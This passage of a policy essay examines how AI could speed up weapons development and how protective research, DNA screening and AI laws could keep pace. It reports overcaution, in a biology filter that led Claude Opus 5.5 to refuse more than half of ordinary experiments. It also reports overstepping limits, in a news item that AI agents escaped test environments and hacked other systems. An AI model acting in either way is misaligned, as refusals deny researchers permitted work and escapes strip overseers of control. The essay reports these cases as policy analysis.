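Factories change more slowly. The United States has the leading AI companies, but it makes millions fewer military drones a year than Ukraine (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America*). Ukraine still depends on China for important components that are hard to replace in the quantities and at the prices it needs (Fulco, *Ukrajina smanjuje zavisnost od kineskih dronova, ali ključni nedostaci i dalje postoje*). It plans to double its drone production in 2027 (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів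 у 2027 році*). That is fast for a factory, but the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year.

Money could ease part of this bottleneck. A Ukrainian drone maker quoted in РБК-Україна's *Не брак потужностей* says the industry's biggest problem is uneven funding, not a lack of capacity. Better software can also make up for a shortage of drones. If one drone in ten hits its target, an update that raised the rate to three in ten would have the same effect as tripling production. The update could also be installed on drones already in storage, if their chips can run it. Autonomous weapons could therefore become much more dangerous before factories produce many more of them.

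Such weapons also threaten people inside the countries that own them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and that an automated army would remove this check.

### Chemical weapons: a proposal is not a product

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed that a drug-design model could also propose poisons. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. The result attracted attention because chemists use the same kind of model to find medicines. Today's models are far more capable, but the demonstration still shows that proposing molecules is the part of the work AI can speed up most.

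The researchers made none of the molecules. Each was a prediction, and AI is still unreliable at predicting many chemical properties. Someone would have to find out whether a molecule could be made, obtain the ingredients, produce it without being poisoned, and check that it was stable and as toxic as the model had predicted. An international treaty bans chemical weapons and controls many of the ingredients. Chemicals also can't multiply after release as pathogens can, so an attacker who wants to harm more people generally has to make more of the chemical.

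A longer list of poisons would also do little for attackers who can't make the ones chemists have known for decades. It would help a state with good laboratories more, because the state could make and test the candidates. Small groups would gain more from AI advice on practical chemistry than from a longer list.

This protection may weaken sooner than the laboratory bottleneck in biology. Chemistry involves less waiting than work with living cells, and robots already do more of it. If automated chemistry became cheap, the remaining obstacles would be controls on ingredients and checks on who uses the machines.

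### Nuclear weapons: more researchers, same uranium

The basic physics of the atomic bomb is more than 80 years old, so a shortage of ideas is not what stops most countries from building one. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, specialised plants, and governments restrict the sale of the equipment they need. International inspectors monitor civilian nuclear sites, and satellites can often spot new construction.

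The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than four fifths of its money on plants to produce fissile material. If the remaining fifth had all gone to research, and the project's time had been divided in the same way, instant research would have made the project only 1.25 times as fast. AI could also improve the design of the plants, so the true limit might be somewhat higher, but someone would still have to build and run them.

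A state that already has such plants would gain more from AI than a terrorist group would, because it could use better simulations and engineering straight away. Even so, AI labour alone should speed up work on nuclear weapons less than work on any other technology in the table.

### Weapons that do not exist yet

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists four kinds of destructive technology that a century of progress in a decade might bring. One is new biological weapons, which would still have to pass through the laboratory. The others depend even more on manufacturing:

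- **Drone swarms.** Engineers can already build flying drones the size of a bumblebee. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. They add that swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.
- **Huge nuclear arsenals.** The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. A far larger industrial base could multiply it again, and would make a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely if war broke out.
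- **Atomically precise manufacturing.** This would mean building objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Living cells do something similar when they make proteins, so some version is possible. In principle, it could produce medicines and computer chips as well as the other weapons on the list.

As the hangar comparison shows, eight billion drones would take up little space, but making them at a rate of 10 million a year would take 800 years.

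### How a late technology could arrive suddenly

The 800-year figure holds only if production never grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI and skilful robots could eventually do almost all the work of mining, making parts and building factories, including factories for more robots. Human labour would then no longer limit growth, and they think industrial output could double every few years or even every few months.

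If drone production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, making the eight billion drones would take about ten years instead of 800. The factories would have made only 4% of them after five years, and would make about half in the last year. Nuclear arsenals could grow in the same way if robots also built the mines and plants. A field can stay near the bottom of the ranking for years and then rise quickly, because one improvement in robotics removes the bottleneck in many fields at once.

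Robots need better control and lower prices. Control is largely a software problem, which AI research could help solve. Prices tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience. Solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper per watt after 1976 while total capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, so the price fell by about 27% on average each time capacity doubled.

The same figures also support the sceptics. Solar power took almost half a century to grow 100,000-fold, which is about 17 doublings, or one roughly every three years. Doubling every few months would be many times faster than one of the most successful industries in history has managed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to living things, some of which multiply within days, as proof that faster growth is possible. But bacteria need only simple nutrients, while a robot needs chips, motors and metals from thousands of suppliers. If Jones's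 argument about bottlenecks is right, robot production would grow only as fast as the supply of the component that robots cannot yet make.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They compare the dexterity of early-2025 general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* notes that large jumps in technology are rare, but that smartphones and automatic translation went from niche to very widespread in less than a decade once they were good or cheap enough.

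The sceptics have the better case for the next five years, because robots still do only a narrow range of laboratory work and even a rich country cannot quickly match Ukraine's drone factories. Their case is weaker over 20 years, because nothing in the argument rules out capable robots, and growth would speed up once they arrived. Governments would probably see a huge nuclear build-up coming, since the factories, mines and power stations it required would be hard to hide, but they might miss a small drone factory.

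Fear of a late technology can also cause harm before the technology exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a missile defence so good that its owner could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that expected such a defence within a few years might feel pressure to strike first, even if the engineers later failed to build it.

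## Can protective research be brought forward?

Without intervention, AI labour will speed up some dangers before the protections against them. Governments, companies and research funders can try to change that order by advancing protective technologies, holding back dangerous ones, or both. This strategy is called *differential technology development*.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a philosophy paper from 2002, introduced the idea under almost the same name. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial value, especially one that needs no rare materials or large factories, because some country or company would break any ban. An imperfect ban works well enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating weapon that could do irreversible harm after a single breach. But governments have some influence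 over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed this into an approach for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They recommend advancing defensive technologies, such as vaccines; safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels. The approach requires foresight about what a technology will do and some control over its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

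*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that future AI could take over some preparations, but that others have to start before it arrives. Looking at how much time AI could save on each task helps to tell them apart. Suppose AI will be ten times faster than people at design work a year from now. If everyone waited for the AI, a design task that takes people a year would finish only about five weeks later than if they started today. A vaccine that is ready for trials today would be delayed by the whole year, because faster design work wouldn't shorten the trials. So the slow steps should start first, even if that means testing a design that AI could later improve.

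### Why the plan could fail

Much research is hard to sort into protective and dangerous. Bostrom's list of technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible includes surveillance, on the grounds that it helps governments enforce rules, yet cheap AI surveillance now looks like one of the first dangers to arrive. A model that finds software flaws is also hard to classify, because both attackers and defenders can use it. But better ventilation and faster patching have few harmful uses, so funders can start there without settling the harder cases.

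Rivals may also refuse to wait. Sandbrink and colleagues concede, in a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, that delay may be difficult unless one developer or a handful of coordinating ones lead the field. Competition doesn't always lead to recklessness, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states racing to develop a risky technology. In its model, a state that is behind holds off using the technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. The objection also applies mainly to delay, since a country can develop a vaccine whatever its rivals do.

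Predictions of which fields will speed up first can also be wrong. The 2025 forecasts got the broad order right but badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so a plan that depends on exact dates would be fragile. A government that blocks the wrong research may lose a cure, which is worse than wasting money on preparing for the wrong pathogen. This is another reason to put more effort into speeding up protection than into slowing down everything that might be dangerous.

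Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that speeding up all sectors equally can lower the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run. One reason is that the world spends less time at each dangerous stage. If the risk at a stage is 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 4.9% over 50 years but only 0.5% over five. The other reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. But AI labour will not speed up all sectors equally, and if protections lag behind, the yearly risk could rise in the meantime. The result is therefore a good argument against slowing everything down, but only a weak one against changing the order in which fields advance.

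Some people doubt that technology shifts the *offence-defence balance* much, arguing that the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure how easy it is to attack or defend. That seems right, since people may avoid a war because attacking has become so destructive.

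### When publishing helps defenders

Scientists who discover something dangerous have to decide whether to publish it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders a lot if they did not already know about the danger, a good defence exists, and people can adopt it cheaply.

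On these criteria, publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, at least once the developer has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, and a patch can remove it completely and reach users over the internet. Publishing how to make a dangerous virus is usually worse. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. The balance improves if researchers can develop a treatment within a reasonable time.

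Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. AI makes publication more dangerous by helping less-skilled people use what they read, and it makes secrecy less useful by helping skilled people rediscover what others have kept secret. In software, AI has also weakened the case for disclosing flaws promptly by finding them faster than volunteers can fix them.

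### What happens when both sides invest more

AI labour gives attackers and defenders more capacity at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used a simple model to work out who gains. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

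*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a system has 1,000 flaws, the model gives these results:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender finds as many | Usable if the defender finds twice as many, or all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 200 | 160 | 120 |
| 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 900 | 90 | 0 |

More searching at first helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because the defender has missed fewer of them. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws more often, which would help the defender sooner. But the turning point comes later in practice than in this theoretical model, because a flaw the defender has found stays dangerous until users install the patch. Nobody knows how many flaws most programs contain, so it is hard to say whether today's software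 has reached that point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- At low levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- A defence at full strength stops nearly every attack at the point it covers.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point at full strength.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds at least partly if it succeeds at one.

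They contrast this with missile defence, where interceptors sometimes miss. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, two of ten missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 20 get through. More investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender can't build enough interceptors to stop every missile.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest that specific medicines resemble interceptors more than patches. A vaccine usually protects people only partly, and no one can prepare a vaccine for every virus that somebody might design. More investment by both sides might therefore not eventually favour defenders. Clean indoor air is more promising because it reduces the spread of many airborne diseases at once. Such measures could bring defenders much closer to covering every case than developing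 one medicine per threat.

### Early access and withheld methods

Giving defenders early access to a model lets them search for flaws before attackers can. In the example above, an attacker who finds 500 of the 1,000 flaws can use 250 of them if the defender has also found 500. If a head start lets the defender find 800, the attacker can use only 100.

Anthropic gave its partners this kind of access through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. There is strong evidence that early access finds flaws, such as Mozilla's record with Firefox, but much weaker evidence that it prevents attacks, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it. Early access also favours large companies that already have security staff, while independent researchers have to work with weaker tools.

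Companies can also withhold methods, which forces attackers to discover them on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an early attempt in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI's secrecy about their cryptography findings probably won't delay attackers for long either, and meanwhile outside scientists can't check the work or build on it.

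This problem is harder in biology because fixes take longer. Anthropic's filters for biological risk reduce the help an attacker can get, but they also led Claude Opus 5.5 to refuse more than half of the ordinary experiments in the prediction test described earlier. Such refusals directly hinder vaccine researchers. Better checks on who is asking could help, since an established vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user could then get different answers to the same question.

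### Screening DNA orders

Most biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies instead of making it themselves, so the companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening targets a physical step that AI cannot do for an attacker, getting the material. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to voluntary efforts by private companies after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002.

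On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers have to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified
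- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

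The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms that experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the policy leaves out very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it doesn't cover synthesisers already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts NIST will get enough money to do its part quickly.

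AI makes the screening harder. Many programs flag an order because it resembles a known dangerous sequence, and AI tools can propose proteins that look different but might work in the same way. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, redesigned harmful proteins on a computer and found that some screening programs missed many of the new versions. They worked with the developers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught on average about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the judgement about which would work is a prediction.

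The study is good evidence that defenders can repair this kind of software quickly, much as they patch other programs. The team also kept its most sensitive data out of the paper and let an outside organisation decide which researchers could see it. But 97% is not complete protection, and the programs will need more repairs as design tools improve.

There is less evidence that screening stops attacks, because attempts are rare. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that by 2030 Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that 90% applied only to the suppliers that screen, as few as 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. This is why Sentinel Bio also wants to stop attackers from learning which suppliers are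 lax.

Screening should be only a modest burden on ordinary science if the software raises few false alarms, though Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Many of those who would bear the burden support screening. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, backs verifiable screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter calling for a legal requirement, whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want the requirement, because they compete with companies that skip the checks.

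### Limits on biological data

Biological design tools are weak where they lack data, so keeping some data out of training can preserve a bottleneck. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, did this with Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025. It left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. But anyone can download Evo 2, so a well-equipped team with the missing data could train it further.

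Limits on what data developers may use to train a model are still mostly voluntary. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September would direct the government's cyber security agency to strengthen protections for biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber defences for biotech*). That could make theft harder, but it would not restrict developers' choice of training data.

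Broad restrictions would greatly hinder useful research, since AlphaFold depended on decades of open data and vaccine researchers need to study dangerous viruses. It would make more sense to restrict only the scarce data that link a virus's genes to its traits. Funders could require controlled access to new datasets of this kind before anyone publishes them. Acting later would be much harder, because nobody can recall data that thousands of people have already copied.

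### Trials, factories and masks

Researchers can finish some of the steps that must happen in sequence before an emergency begins. If a drug for a known pathogen completed its safety tests and first two trial phases before an outbreak, 60 of the typical 108 months from candidate to launch would already be done.

The final trial can't test whether a drug works if nobody has the disease. American regulators can then approve the drug on evidence of benefit in animals and safety in people. They approved tecovirimat for smallpox this way in 2018, long after the disease had disappeared, and the government stockpiled it. In later trials, tecovirimat didn't speed up recovery from mpox, a related disease. It might still work against smallpox, but a stockpile can provide less protection than its owners think.

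The COVID-19 vaccines are better evidence for preparation. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses had shown which protein a vaccine should target, so developers could design candidates within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That would require tested vaccine designs for the main virus families, along with factories and trial sites that can switch to a new product at short notice.

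Masks and air cleaning don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak shrinks once protective measures prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Good masks could prevent some of them on the first day if they had already been made and distributed. A stockpile of reusable masks would also help against natural pandemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack ever came.

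These measures hardly limit what scientists may do, unlike withholding methods or restricting models. They cost money, though, and political support for them is unreliable. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Gronvall thinks governments should spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, and regards DNA screening as one tool among many.

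### What the law covers

Most new AI laws and proposals concern whether a company may release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the Act exempts research.

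The US Congress has three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could slow the dangerous fields, but they would also slow AI's contribution to vaccines and software patches.

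| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 | Sale of models |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act (US) | Proposed | Use and release of dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | The same, and the pace of AI progress |
| DNA screening policy (US) | Issued, full effect in October 2027 | Materials for federally funded research |
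| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 (US) | Proposed | Materials in the wider DNA market |
| Policy on high-risk life sciences (US) | Issued in July 2026 | Which research takes place |

Controls on release come too late for some dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to discover the weaknesses in cryptography, so a rule covering only release would not have prevented the discovery, though it could have limited how many people were able to repeat it.

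DNA screening affects the order more directly, because it slows attackers while defenders prepare. It may spread beyond the United States. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards without a treaty, to keep access to the American market.

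The July policy on life sciences comes closest to the part of differential technology development that delays risky research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". Accelerating protective technology depends mainly on budgets, and none of the measures in the table would, as described, pay for a vaccine trial, a factory or a stockpile of masks.
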